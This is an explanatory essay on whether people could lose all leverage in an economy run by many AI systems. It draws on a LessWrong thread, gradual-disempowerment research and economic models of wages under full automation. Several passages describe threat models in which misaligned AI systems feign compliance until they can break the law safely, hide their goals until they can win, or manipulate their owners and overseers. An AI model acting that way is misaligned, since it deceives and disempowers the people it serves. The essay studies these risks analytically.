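# Could people be left with no leverage and nothing to trade in an economy run by many AI systems?

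## What is the scenario, and what does it assume?

A multipolar AI scenario is a possible future in which many AI systems, or many groups that run them, hold power and none can dictate to the rest. Most accounts of AI catastrophe instead describe a single system that escapes its makers and takes over. Some people who think about AI risk believe a world of many systems could go just as badly for people, without any takeover. The systems would gradually come to do most of the work and hold most of the property. They would be indifferent to people, who would have nothing left to sell and no way to press for better treatment.

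A short statement of this argument appears in the comments on a long LessWrong paper, *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes of training* (January 2024). LessWrong is a web forum that hosts much of the discussion of AI risk. The paper argues that AI systems able to do new science on the scale of the Manhattan Project or of curing cancer will by default pursue goals nobody intended. It also argues that such a system could probably escape any containment developers would realistically use, and that its actions after that would very likely leave people powerless or dead.

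### The exchange under the paper

One commenter objected that this conclusion assumed a sudden jump from AI that can hardly escape human control to AI that can do as it pleases. If abilities rose smoothly, the commenter argued, there would be a long period in which an AI with alien goals did better by compromising with people and other AI systems than by fighting them. Takeover attempts are risky, and an agent strong enough to consider one can probably find a safer way to achieve its goals. Only a system vastly more powerful than the rest of the world combined, including other AI systems, could ignore these risks. The commenter wanted an argument either that a single system would capture nearly all power while people were still in charge, or that AI systems would attempt a takeover despite the risks and the rival AI systems in their way.

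A co-author denied that the paper relied on a sudden jump, arguing that AI systems living under human laws would comply, or seem to, while they gathered power and trust, and would break the law once they could do so safely. A whole population of them could do this and divide the proceeds. The critic doubted that AI systems would unite against humanity or have much use for crime, since they could become far richer than people by selling their labour honestly. In the critic's view, they could easily kill people but would have almost no reason to, just as Jeff Bezos has no reason to steal from a minimum-wage worker to protect his power.

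Another reply in the thread granted the critic nearly all of this but still reached a grim conclusion. It assumed a slow takeoff in which many AI systems gradually take over the economy, generally obey laws to the extent that other AI systems enforce them, and care about people roughly as people care about flies. Under these assumptions, people would eventually have "approximately zero leverage, and approximately zero value to trade", and mining their cities for raw materials would be worth more than their labour.

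The Bezos comparison does not really answer this point. Someone strong may harm someone weak to remove a threat or to take what they have. Bezos has neither motive, because the worker is harmless and owns little that Bezos would want. People in the scenario are harmless too, but they hold the land, metal and power supply of every city on Earth, which AI systems might want. The critic answered this separately, arguing that AI systems would not want to weaken property rights they relied on themselves.

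### Four terms

In a *slow takeoff*, AI abilities rise over years, with no sudden jump that puts one system far ahead of the rest. A shipping company might hand its bookkeeping to AI one year, its contract negotiations a few years later and eventually its management, while its competitors do the same with systems about as good.

Gradual progress of this kind makes a *multipolar* world easier to imagine, since nobody gets far enough ahead to shut the others out. *Superintelligence 17*, a reading-group guide to philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, defines a multipolar scenario as one where no single agent takes over the world. For example, if five companies and three governments each ran a large fleet of AI systems of similar strength, any one that tried to give orders would face seven rivals.

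A *misaligned AI* has goals that differ from those its makers, or people in general, would want. It need not be very capable. One participant in the thread pointed to the recommendation systems of YouTube and TikTok, which have harmful side effects that their engineers have not found it practical to remove. The misaligned AIs in the scenario are indifferent to people rather than hostile, much as a builder who drains a pond to lay a car park has nothing against the flies that bred there.

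*Leverage* is the ability to get better terms from others by withholding something they need or otherwise making them worse off. Harbour pilots have leverage because large ships cannot dock safely without them. If the ships steered themselves, going on strike would not get the pilots higher pay.

### The argument, step by step

The original comment is a few sentences long. It describes what would follow if certain assumptions came true, but includes no argument that they will. Spelled out, the reasoning has six steps.

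| | Step | Questions that test it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI systems do nearly all valuable work. | How could AI systems come to run the economy without seizing it? |
| 2 | AI systems control most resources. | The same question, and: Could people live on what they own? |
| 3 | These systems are indifferent to people. | What could protect people who have nothing to trade? |
| 4 | Law binds an AI system only as far as other AI systems enforce it. | Would AI systems enforce laws that protect people who produce nothing? Do present AI agents obey rules, police one another or collude? |
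| 5 | So people can neither pay AI systems nor threaten them. | What would human work be paid once AI can do all of it? What bargaining power would people keep once their work is not needed? |
| 6 | So what people hold goes to other uses. | When would the land, energy and metal people use be worth more than their work? What happened when weaker human groups held what stronger ones wanted? |

The first four steps are assumptions, and the last two are supposed to follow from them. There are some gaps on the way.

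Doing the work is different from controlling the resources. A tractor does most of the work on a farm but owns none of it. *Superintelligence 17* summarises a scenario from Bostrom's book in which cheap machine substitutes pull human wages down to roughly the price of the machines, perhaps below what a person needs to survive, and capital, including AI, earns all the income. Humans still hold the wealth in this scenario because they can own that capital. The owners become very wealthy, but people who own nothing may have to rely on charity or redistribution, which is a bleak prospect for many.

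For the wealth to end up with the AI systems themselves, something has to have gone wrong between the systems and their owners. A participant in the thread argued that competition should stop an AI from getting rich by selling its labour. If anyone can train another AI to do the same job, profits should shrink, as they do in any trade that is easy to enter. The same commenter thought this could fail mainly because getting an AI to work productively for its owner might prove too hard, though legal barriers were another possibility. Misalignment therefore explains both why AI systems give people no weight and how they, rather than their owners, could come to hold the resources. A reader who expects owners to keep reasonable control should doubt that the systems would come to hold the resources, whether or not the systems would be kind to people. Researchers who write about gradual disempowerment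 have proposed other ways people might lose control without any dramatic failure.

The assumption about law probably matters most. Bostrom's world starts with strong protection of property rights, whereas in the thread's scenario people have only as much protection as AI systems choose to provide. For example, a retired teacher may own shares in a data centre but have no work to offer that is worth anything to anyone. If the AI systems that enforce contracts also enforce hers, she receives dividends and can pay for food, so the claim that people cannot pay is false in her case. If they don't, her shares give her no income. The critic's main reply was that AI systems that benefit from stable and predictable law would have reason to uphold it, including the parts that happen to give people an income.

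The move to the final step rests on an unstated assumption in the original comment, that an AI system would gain more than it lost by taking people's holdings. Even a system that gave no weight to people's welfare would have to spend effort on seizing their property, and it might provoke other systems that had an interest in the property or in the rule it broke. Most flies live out their lives undisturbed because nobody wants what they have. People would likewise be safe only as long as their land and metal were not worth the trouble of taking.

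### Richer, poor or dead

People who argue about this scenario often have quite different endings in mind, and the thread was no exception.

In the mildest version, people own a tiny share of an enormous total and live better than anyone does today. The critic suggested that AI systems might own 99.99% of the universe and people 0.01%, with everyone many orders of magnitude richer because the universe is so big. How well people live depends on the size of the total. Suppose today's world income is 100, all of it goes to people, and the population stays fixed. An income share of 0.01% is then worth 100 only after the economy has grown ten-thousandfold, which takes about 35 years at 30% a year and more than three centuries at 3%. If the economy has grown only a hundredfold, the same share is worth 1, a hundredth of people's present income, and most of them could not live on that.

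"Relative disempowerment" usually means a loss of influence that leaves people materially well off, and "absolute disempowerment" the loss of the means to meet basic needs. In the figures, the same 0.01% can correspond to either.

People who cannot buy food, and cannot grow it because the land is being used for something else, will die even if nobody intends it and no AI system attacks them. One participant saw no strong reason for AI systems to go out of their way to kill people who don't resist, but could imagine large collateral damage if the systems fought each other over resources. A critic, commenting on the kind of future the paper describes, put the chance of violent conflict nearer to 70% than to 95%. The critic was also very worried about war among AI systems, but saw it mainly as a breakdown of the institutions that keep the peace, and thought it imprecise to call it a problem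 of technical misalignment.

The critic complained that if the paper meant to count the mild ending as a catastrophe, it should be far clearer about that. One of the paper's writers agreed that it would be extremely misleading to use the word, without a warning, for a future in which everyone is better off in every way, and said they had not meant to do so. Another participant was less reassured, because about 95% of what they cared about lay in the cosmic endowment, meaning the matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth could ever reach. They thought that if AI systems ended up with most of it, even lawfully, the result would be about as bad as a violent takeover.

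That disagreement is about what the resources are for, so no forecast could settle it. Having 0.01% of a large enough universe can satisfy someone who mainly wants people now alive, and their children, to live well, but not someone who cares about what fills the rest. The proponent of the multipolar scenario had a worse outcome in mind, in which people lose even the 0.01% if every step of the argument holds.

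### How this differs from takeover by one AI

The older picture of AI catastrophe involves a single AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *agi ruin* illustrates it with the paperclip maximizer, an imagined AI whose only aim is to make as many paperclips as possible. It improves itself, gathers resources and persuades its programmers that it is friendly. It hides its real aim until it is almost certain to win once it acts openly.

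An alert developer might in principle catch such a system before that move. In the multipolar scenario, it is hard to say what a developer would look for. Every purchase of land or machinery may be legal, and no system has to hide its goals or agree on a plan with the others. The systems may compete bitterly throughout. Because people could lose their position this way without any collusion, the earlier debate over whether AI systems would collude against them becomes somewhat less important.

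The proponent did not think the disagreement with the critic was about takeoff speed. The critic's case for cooperation applied to the period in which people still have something that AI systems need or fear. A slower takeoff makes that period longer but doesn't give people anything more to offer once it ends. The proponent guessed that the critic was relying on something else. Perhaps the critic expected AI systems to be partly aligned, and so to care about people at least a little. Or perhaps the critic thought people could set up laws robust enough to last even though no group of AI systems was fully happy with them and all the systems would prefer some other laws. The proponent, who admitted not knowing much history, had the impression that weaker human groups in a comparable position had fared badly, even when the stronger side was politically divided.

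The critic replied that people could hold leverage by owning capital, or could draw income from institutions set up in advance, as pensioners do now. Speed matters here because such institutions take time to build, and people who live on wages need time to acquire property before the wages disappear. A slow takeoff would also give researchers more time to work out how to use AI systems to address misalignment. The pace of change could well decide whether the assumptions about ownership, indifference and law come true, but if they all do, people end up no better placed after a thirty-year takeoff than after a three-year one.

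## How could AI systems come to run the economy without seizing it?

The argument begins with AI systems doing nearly all valuable work and controlling most resources. They could get a long way towards this without force or fraud, because owners and managers might hand the work over themselves, one piece at a time. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes the commercial pressures that could push owners and managers to do this.

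### One firm, four handovers

Alder is a furniture maker with sales of £20 million a year, a wage bill of £8 million and a profit of £1 million. It has many competitors of about the same size. When most of them cut costs, competition lowers prices by about the amount saved. A firm that makes the same cuts therefore still earns £1 million in profit, while a firm that doesn't earns £1 million minus the saving.

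At first, AI does tasks such as drafting quotes, answering routine emails and matching invoices to orders, and the office staff check the results. Suppose this saves a company £600,000 a year, mostly in overtime and temporary staff. A rival that refuses to use AI sees its profit fall to £400,000, which it can survive on for a while. Going back would cost the company little, since the people who used to write the quotes still work there.

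Next, AI takes over whole jobs. Alder stops replacing clerks who leave, and after a few years this saves £1.5 million a year. A rival that adopted AI for tasks but kept its clerks now loses £500,000 a year. To return to human clerks, Alder would have to hire and train people, and there may be few to hire. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and individuals to stop investing in skills once they think AI will soon have them.

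The third handover is management. AI schedules the workshop, sets prices and decides who works on what. Alder gains less from saving salaries than from speed, because it can reprice its whole catalogue overnight when timber prices rise, while a rival waits for Monday's meeting. If faster decisions and lower stocks save Alder £1.3 million, the rival loses £300,000 a year. The rival could have a manager approve everything its AI decides, but with several hundred decisions a day, she will either delay them all or stop reading them. By now nobody at Alder could easily take management back from the AI, because nobody remembers the reasons for the current prices and shifts.

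Finally, AI takes over Alder's purchasing and investing. It buys timber from suppliers' AI systems, which offer spare loads at a discount to any buyer that can accept within seconds, and it decides whether to build a second factory. If this saves £1.2 million, a rival with human buyers loses £200,000 a year. To return to human buyers, Alder would need a new purchasing department and suppliers that still employ people to take orders by phone.

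The figures are made up, and real competition is rarely this tight. A firm with few rivals can afford to keep its managers, and some customers will pay extra for human work. PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring* (2026) reports a survey of small and medium-sized US firms in which 23% said they had gained customers who specifically wanted a person to do the job. That demand might protect a cabinetmaker's job, but it probably wouldn't protect a timber buyer's.

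A law could also remove the competitive disadvantage of employing people. If every furniture maker had to employ a human purchasing manager, none would lose out to the others by doing so. Kulveit and colleagues point out that current rules instead favor AI, since employers face minimum wages, safety standards and social security contributions for people and few equivalent costs for AI. Furniture makers could also still lose business to foreign competitors, unless those competitors' governments passed the same law.

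### The gradual disempowerment thesis

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well partly because these systems could not function without human work and thought. People also steer them deliberately, for instance by voting or boycotting a company, but the researchers think the need for people has probably mattered more and is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen an economy without it. If that need goes, deliberate steering also gets harder, since a strike puts little pressure on an employer who has AI ready to replace the strikers.

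Their economic argument is that firms produce what workers want because workers have wages to spend. Most people can buy coffee because somebody pays them to work, and farmers and shippers supply it because those people can pay for it. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and the labour share, the part of national income paid for human work, has stayed near 60% for over a century. If AI does the work, by default the money stops going mainly to workers, and firms have less reason to produce what workers want.

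Kulveit and colleagues think people could end up either relatively or absolutely disempowered. In the relative case, people live on ownership or redistribution and the economy grows quickly, but a rising share of activity goes into things like enormous computing facilities that serve no human purpose. In the absolute case, AI systems might outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, or firms might stop maintaining supply chains for goods people use because the customers have too little money. Kulveit and colleagues also think entertainment in virtual worlds could be abundant while some necessities became unaffordable.

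Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described an earlier version of this story in *What failure looks like* (2019), in which people slowly lose control. Machine learning is good at pursuing goals that are easy to measure, such as raising profit or reducing reported crime. Companies and governments would rely on it more and more, and the measured goals would drift away from what people wanted, perhaps without a moment when everyone agreed that something had gone wrong. Christiano also described a more abrupt ending, in which AI systems that seek influence behave well while that helps them and stop once people can no longer recover.

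*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, describes automated companies in materials, construction, property and utilities that trade with one another until they need nothing from outside. This network, which Critch called a "production web", sells people plenty of cheap goods for years, then gradually uses up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen they need to live. Critch told the story three times, changing whether managers or engineers lose their jobs first and whether banks keep up. All three versions end the same way because competition drives each of them, so he doubted that fixing or shutting down one AI system or company would be enough.

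Competition explains why people drop out of production, but it doesn't explain why the output would go to uses that shareholders hate. A company whose AI faithfully served its shareholders would be just as automated and would trade in the same web. Pollution may be part of the answer, since a company can profit from poisoning a river even if its own shareholders drink from it, but people have long passed laws against that. For the rest to happen, something has to weaken the owners' control over their companies.

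### Who buys the output if people have no wages?

A common objection is that full automation would defeat itself, because companies that stop paying wages soon run out of customers. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) built an economic model of this problem in *The AI Layoff Trap* and found that companies would run into it anyway.

Suppose ten identical firms each pay a wage of 100 per job, AI can do the same job for 30, and workers spend their entire wage on these firms' goods and find no other income after losing their jobs. Replacing one worker saves a firm 70 and reduces the ten firms' combined sales by 100. The firm bears only 10 of that loss, so it comes out 60 ahead. All ten firms follow the same reasoning. For every job each of them cuts, each firm saves 70 but loses 100 in sales, which leaves it 30 worse off. A firm that foresaw this would still do better by replacing its workers,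 because if it held back, it would miss out on the saving and still lose sales from its rivals' job cuts.

In general, if *w* is the wage, *λ* the share of income that workers spend in the sector and *η* the share of lost income they recover from new jobs or benefits, each replacement destroys sales of

*ℓ* = *λ*(1 − *η*)*w*.

Each of the *N* firms weighs its saving *s* against only *ℓ*/*N*. Because some jobs are harder to automate than others, the model also includes an integration cost that rises with the share of jobs automated, at a rate *k*. Each firm then automates a share (*s* − *ℓ*/*N*)/*k* of its jobs, while the best share for the firms as a group is (*s* − *ℓ*)/*k* (as long as both lie between zero and one). In the paper's milder example, workers spend half their income in the sector and recover 30% of what they lose. That makes *ℓ* equal to 35, and when there are very many firms,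 they automate twice as much as would be best for them as a group.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas found that having the owners do the buying only partly helps. The problem disappears if owners spend at least a fraction *ℓ*/*s* of their profits in the same sector. That fraction is half in the milder illustration but about 143%, an impossible share, in the ten-firm example. They conclude that only a tax on automation, set equal to the sales each firm destroys for its rivals, would fully solve the problem.

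The model is a weak objection to the scenario, though. It predicts that firms will automate too much, and nothing in it makes them stop. It also covers a single sector in a single period, with no AI systems among the buyers. In a whole economy, money that firms no longer spend on wages goes to others, such as shareholders, lenders or landowners. Total demand collapses only if they neither spend nor invest it. For example, furniture makers could go bankrupt while sellers of power stations have more orders than they can fill.

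Spending of this kind is already large. US data-centre construction reached a record annual pace of $105.2 billion in October 2026, nearly double the figure a year earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *US labor market loses 6,000 Jobs in November* (2026). The investors presumably expect customers at the end of the chain. Those customers are now mostly people, or companies that sell to people, but they could also be wealthy owners who want things built, or AI systems buying more computing capacity. In Critch's production web, for example, automated companies buy most of what other automated companies make.

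Demand may well fail in some industries, and a slump could slow the transition or provoke governments into acting, but I don't expect it to block the transition. If owners or AI systems take over as the buyers, companies won't need most people as workers or customers.

### Whose money is it?

If an AI system runs a factory for the family that owns it, the family still decides how to spend the profit. For people to be left with no leverage and nothing to trade, AI systems would have to own the factory and spend the profit on their own aims, or the human owners' control would have to exist only on paper.

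Current law generally allows only the first arrangement. An AI system is not a legal person, so it can't own land or shares, and an account it operates belongs to the person or company that opened it. A company can own all these things, and its directors may follow an AI's advice on almost every decision, but they remain answerable for the company. Kulveit and colleagues mention that some AI systems might "effectively own themselves", which would require changing the law or getting around it. Critch imagined automated companies moving to digital currencies, leaving regulators unable to trace their payments.

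People could lose actual control of the economy without any change in their legal control. Christiano imagined investors who own shares in increasingly profitable companies and try to use the money to affect the world, but their advisers manipulate them into thinking they have succeeded. In Critch's story, board members can no longer tell whether their companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it.

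Suppose Alder's owners ask for a £5 million dividend, and the AI gives them a convincing forecast showing that the new factory needs the money. If many AI systems compete, another one could earn a fee by showing the owners that the forecast is wrong, and they could then put it in charge. The owners lose control only if every adviser, auditor and replacement they could hire would mislead them too, or if nobody would carry out the order to switch.

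This seems to me the hardest part of the gradual story to believe, because it requires AI systems from many rival suppliers to be untrustworthy in much the same way. Christiano did give a reason why this might happen. If people give more influence to systems that seem honest, then seeming honest becomes the best way for any system to gain influence, whatever its aims. Whether people could tell honest systems from those that only seem honest depends on how well they can test them, and competition among furniture makers doesn't determine that.

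### Where things stood in late 2026

Companies were using AI widely by the autumn of 2026 but had delegated much less to it. The US Census Bureau asks businesses every two weeks whether they have used AI in any business function in the last two weeks. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) averages the results over six surveys. Among firms with at least 250 employees, the share answering yes rose from around 30% in February to 40.7% by early October. It was 23.3% among firms with one to four employees. These figures can't be compared with those from 2025, because the Bureau used to ask only about AI use in producing goods or services. Later figures may be hard to compare too, because the Bureau replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in the questionnaire from 19 October because of an executive order.

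Other surveys find higher rates of AI use, probably because they ask different questions of different firms. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, UK, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms used AI. But nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. Over the next three, they expected AI to raise productivity at their firms by an average of 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7%. These would be small changes for a technology that some expect to replace nearly all workers, though executives might not foresee a sudden change.

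The wider job market looked much the same. PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reported that US employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when economists had expected a gain of 90,000, and that the Labor Department took 78,000 jobs off its earlier figures for September and October. But a loss of 6,000 is tiny in a workforce of well over 150 million, and unemployment dipped to 4%. The Hindustan Times put average hiring at 86,000 jobs a month from January to October, up from 9,700 in 2025. Some of the new jobs came from building data centres for AI, which takes construction and factory workers.

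The clearest sign that AI may be replacing workers is among young people. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used records from ADP, the largest US payroll software provider, and found a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, while employment of experienced workers held steady. An August 2026 update put the gap at about 19%, according to a Polish news report, Warszawa w Pigułce's *Sztuczna inteligencja nie musi powodować zwolnień. Wystarczy, że nie będzie pracy* (2026). Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment in this age group fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and rose by about 10% in the less exposed ones. Employers were mostly hiring fewer young people, and there was no general wave of layoffs. The study can't establish how much of the gap AI caused.

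French data show a similar pattern. In *L'IA ne licencie pas (encore) les jeunes* (Bertheau, 2026), a Banque de France economist discusses a study he co-wrote on the hiring of people aged 21 to 29 on permanent contracts. Since the end of 2022, these hires have fallen by 28.3% in the occupations most exposed to generative AI and by 7.5% in the least exposed.

However, in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) found no jump in US graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, even after counting people who wanted a job but had stopped looking. This need not contradict the payroll data, because a graduate who becomes a shop manager instead of a programmer does not count as unemployed.

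By contrast, HeadTopics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* reports that Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had reduced hiring in Canada. The monthly hiring rate for people under 30 fell from 4% to 3.3% in jobs with little exposure to AI, but only from 3.2% to 3% in jobs where AI could most easily replace people. If AI were the main cause, hiring should have fallen more in the second group. I think AI is probably holding back some entry-level hiring in the US and France, but the evidence is mixed enough that I wouldn't be very surprised to be wrong.

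Most firms seem to be at Alder's first handover, with some starting on the second by leaving junior posts empty. In the PYMNTS survey, small firms were about four times as likely to have skipped a hire because of AI as to have laid someone off. A few large companies have gone further. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite the payments company Block, which cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff in February 2026 and said AI had made many of the roles unnecessary.

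There is less sign of the third and fourth handovers, at least among small firms. Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 graduates of its training programme for US small businesses in August 2026, and 86% used AI. Of those users, 84% said AI had not changed their workforce, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026). Only 18% used agentic AI, systems that carry out multi-step work on their own, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (2026). Most relied on ordinary chatbots, which can draft a timber order but leave a person to send it.

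## What would human work be paid once AI can do all of it?

If companies keep handing work to AI until AI systems do every job better than any person could, people might still be hired. Economists have had a reason to think so since the early nineteenth century, when David Ricardo showed that a country can gain from trade even if its partner is better at making everything.

Trade depends on comparative advantage, which means being able to make a good while giving up less of other goods than a trading partner would. Noah Smith, an economics blogger, applied this idea to AI in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024). He described an investor who types faster than any secretary but still hires one, because typing would take time away from making deals. He also imagined an amount of compute that could produce $1,000 of value in an hour as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer,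 while a human doctor would produce only $200. The patient should still see the human, because using the compute for the appointment would give up $2,000 of engineering to gain $1,000 of medical care.

Smith didn't think a huge supply of compute would change this. Its owners would still have to choose where to use it, and a richer society would bid up the price of its best uses. If income per head reached $10 million, people might happily pay $300 for a haircut.

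Smith called this outcome possible, perhaps even likely, but not guaranteed. In his 2026 repost of the essay, he stressed that the outcome depends on a limit on AI that doesn't also limit people. *AI and Comparative Advantage*, published on the economics website Econlib, describes the binding limits as time for people and compute for AI. Compute meets Smith's condition because human brains don't run on chips. But people and AI both need land and energy, so he wants laws to stop data centres from using too much of either. He also assumed that people own the AI systems and receive the profits.

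### Half a basket an hour

People could keep their comparative advantage and still earn almost nothing. In a simple example, an AI system and a person can each make maps or baskets.

| | Maps in an hour | Baskets in an hour | Maps given up for each basket |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| Person | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |

The AI is better at both, but it gives up ten maps for every basket it makes, while the person gives up only two. She should therefore make baskets. In an hour she makes half a basket, which saves the AI 18 seconds, enough time for it to make five maps. She could have made only one map herself in that hour. If the AI gives her three maps for the half-basket, both are better off.

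Suppose an hour of AI time costs one cent. Nobody will pay her more than 0.005 cents for an hour's work, because the AI could make the same half-basket for that amount. She earns 0.05 cents in a ten-hour day. If a day's food costs a dollar, she must work 2,000 days to buy it.

So comparative advantage determines which good she should make, but it doesn't ensure that she can live on the pay. *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* argues that it also doesn't determine how many jobs there are or who receives the gains from trade.

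Smith would probably object to the price of one cent. If an hour of AI time were worth $10,000, the same half-basket would earn her $50. He expects the value of AI time to keep rising as society gets richer. But if a competitor can build and run another machine for a cent an hour, nobody can charge $10,000 for long. Smith can be right only if capacity stays hard to add. He thinks it might, because the cost of building a chip factory has tended to double every four years.

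A tiny wage also needn't mean starvation, because prices would fall too. Her hour's pay still buys half a basket, and if food were as cheap to make as baskets, her day's pay of 0.05 cents might cover a day's meals. But growing food also takes land, and if AI companies would pay one cent a day for the plot that feeds her, she would have to work 20 days to rent it for one day.

### Restrepo's model

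The most careful treatment of this question is *We Won't be Missed* (2025), by the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo. The paper assumes that AI can do every kind of work given enough compute, including physical work through machines, and that the supply of compute keeps growing. Restrepo then asks who would do which work and what they would be paid.

Restrepo's answer depends on whether the work is *bottleneck* or *supplementary*. A growing economy needs more and more bottleneck work. If the amount stays fixed, either growth stops or its price rises without limit. Restrepo suggests energy production, logistics and national security as examples. Supplementary work can stay at the same level while everything else grows, without becoming extremely expensive. His examples include hospitality, crafts, the work of judges and perhaps that of academic economists.

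Restrepo concludes that AI eventually works in every bottleneck. It does not specialise in some and leave the others to people, as it would in a simple story about trade. Suppose AI produced energy and people ran logistics. If energy output grew a thousandfold while the number of human dispatchers stayed the same, power stations would stand idle for lack of parts. Dispatching would become so valuable that companies would use compute for it as well. People may work alongside AI in the bottlenecks, or do supplementary work that nobody bothers to automate.

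This changes how people contribute to output. Before AGI, labour and machines multiply each other's effect, so an economy without workers produces next to nothing. Once AI can handle all the bottlenecks, human work is just an addition to the supply of compute. If AI does some of every kind of work, total output is

*Y* = *A* × (*Q* + Σ CEU(*s*) × *H*(*s*)).

Here *Q* is the economy's total compute, *H*(*s*) is the number of people with skill *s*, and *A* is the extra output from one more unit of compute. CEU(*s*), short for compute-equivalent units, is the compute needed to replace one person with that skill in the task they can do that requires the most compute. The sum expresses all human work as an amount of compute. If *Q* is a million units and human work is equivalent to a thousand, output falls by only 0.05% when half the workforce stops working. Restrepo's title refers to this result.

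In a competitive market, people earn what their work adds to output. The wage for skill *s* is therefore

*W*(*s*) = *A* × CEU(*s*).

The basket maker fits this formula. If the unit of compute is one hour of AI time, *A* is one cent. Replacing her takes 0.001 units of compute if she makes maps and 0.005 if she makes baskets, so her CEU is 0.005 and her wage is 0.005 cents. People whose supplementary work stays unautomated earn less than the formula gives, because at a higher wage, automating their work would be cheaper than employing them.

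Restrepo finds that *A* settles at a constant value, which contradicts Smith's expectation that the value of AI time will rise without limit. An extended version of the model, in which AI also does research, partly supports Smith. In that version, new technology makes each unit of compute more productive, and the equations imply that wages rise with it, though more slowly than the whole economy.

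Wages could follow very different paths before AI can do all human work. If a shortage of compute is holding automation back, total wages rise smoothly. If companies are waiting for AI to learn the work, pay for a skill can drop suddenly. A timber buyer might earn more every year while only she can tell which suppliers are honest, then lose that premium as soon as AI can tell too. Smith mentions a model by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which wages also collapse suddenly at the end.

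### How small could labour's share get?

Restrepo's formula also limits the labour share. It can't be higher than human work's share of all compute, counting human work as compute:

labour share ≤ Σ CEU(*s*) *H*(*s*) / (*Q* + Σ CEU(*s*) *H*(*s*)).

To gauge the size roughly, he uses estimates of the brain's computing power, which run from about 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second. (Elsewhere in the chapter the lower figure is 10^15.) Eight billion people then add up to between 8 × 10^25 and 8 × 10^27 operations a second.

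| Total compute (operations a second) | Limit with the low brain estimate | Limit with the high brain estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10^21, Restrepo's figure for today | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| 10^27 | 7% | 89% |
| 10^30 | 0.008% | 0.8% |
| 10^54, his long-run possibility | practically zero | practically zero |

With today's compute, the limit rules out almost nothing. Restrepo reports that compute has grown roughly a thousandfold in under two decades. At that pace, the billionfold increase needed to reach 10^30 would take about fifty years. Brain estimates are also a crude stand-in for CEU. A pocket calculator can replace a person at long division using a tiny fraction of a brain's computing power, so efficient software could push the limit far below the figures in the table.

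But how well workers live on a labour share of 0.008% depends on how big the economy has become, as it does for someone who owns 0.01% of the universe.

### Would people earn more than before?

Restrepo finds that average wages would be higher with AGI than before it. In his proof, he imagines a small group of workers, typical of the whole workforce, who move to a zone without AI and work as people did before AGI. Suppose the group used to produce $50 million a year and its members now earn only $40 million in the AGI economy. If they moved, the wider economy would lose $40 million of output and the group would produce $50 million, so total output would rise by $10 million. But in a perfectly competitive economy, nobody can raise total output by moving workers around, since someone would already have profited from doing so. The group must therefore be earning at least $50 million.

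The basket maker is in much the same position, since she can always make half a basket and keep it. Both cases assume people can still get everything else they need for production. Restrepo acknowledges that his proof requires compute and human skill to be the only scarce resources. But a zone without AI would need fields, water and power, and would have to outbid the AGI economy for them.

He gives two reasons not to worry too much about this. AGI would help expand the supply of energy and usable land. Even if it didn't, combined income from wages and land would still rise, and people own the land. The second reason doesn't apply to a tenant farmer whose rent has risen faster than her wages, or to anyone in the multipolar scenario, where AI systems hold most of the land.

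In *Discussion*, a comment on the chapter, the economists Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) called the benefits to workers "much less assured". Restrepo compares full automation with an economy that has no compute, but today's workers already benefit from using computers, so going from partial to full automation could lower their pay. They cited evidence that wages have tended to fall when machines took over the most expert part of a job. They also noted that rare minerals might limit growth, and that wealthy AI owners could gain enough political power to pay workers less than their work adds to output.

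Some of their criticism suggests people would have more time. Restrepo assumes that compute will keep growing, but annual gains in microprocessor performance fell from 52% in 1994–2003 to 4% in 2015–2018. They also cited a study of tasks that computer vision can already do, which estimated that employing people for some of them would remain worthwhile for decades even if the cost of automating them halved every year.

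Restrepo disclosed that he has been on the Economic Advisory Council of Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, since May 2025. Anyone can check his algebra, so a reader worried about bias has more reason to examine his assumptions, especially the one about scarce resources, because the reassuring result about wages depends on it.

### When free labour costs too much

Restrepo's equation simply adds an hour of human work to the total. In practice, someone has to find the worker, explain the job, check the result and deal with mistakes. Steve Newman objected to Smith's essay partly on these grounds in *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies In a World of Strong AI* (2024). He argued that an AI could finish many jobs before anyone had explained them to a person.

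The basket maker saves an AI 18 seconds for every hour she works. If the AI spends 20 seconds an hour sending her instructions and inspecting the weave, it loses two seconds by hiring her, even if she works for free. And if a packing line has to stop, waiting for her to finish an order, the lost output could easily be worth more than everything she makes that day.

Mistakes have a similar effect. Say the willow for a basket costs one cent and she ruins one basket in fifty, while the AI ruins none. She then wastes 0.01 cents of willow an hour, twice what her work is worth. Newman thought this problem would be common, since most jobs use valuable inputs that AI could turn into a better product. People might not want a human surgeon, for example, if an AI surgeon had a higher success rate.

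A commenter defended Smith by arguing that AI time would be extremely expensive, because the best systems would be busy with things like fusion research. That could make up for the wasted willow, but not for the time spent on supervision. If AI time costs a million times as much, both the 18 seconds she saves and the 20 seconds spent supervising her are worth a million times as much.

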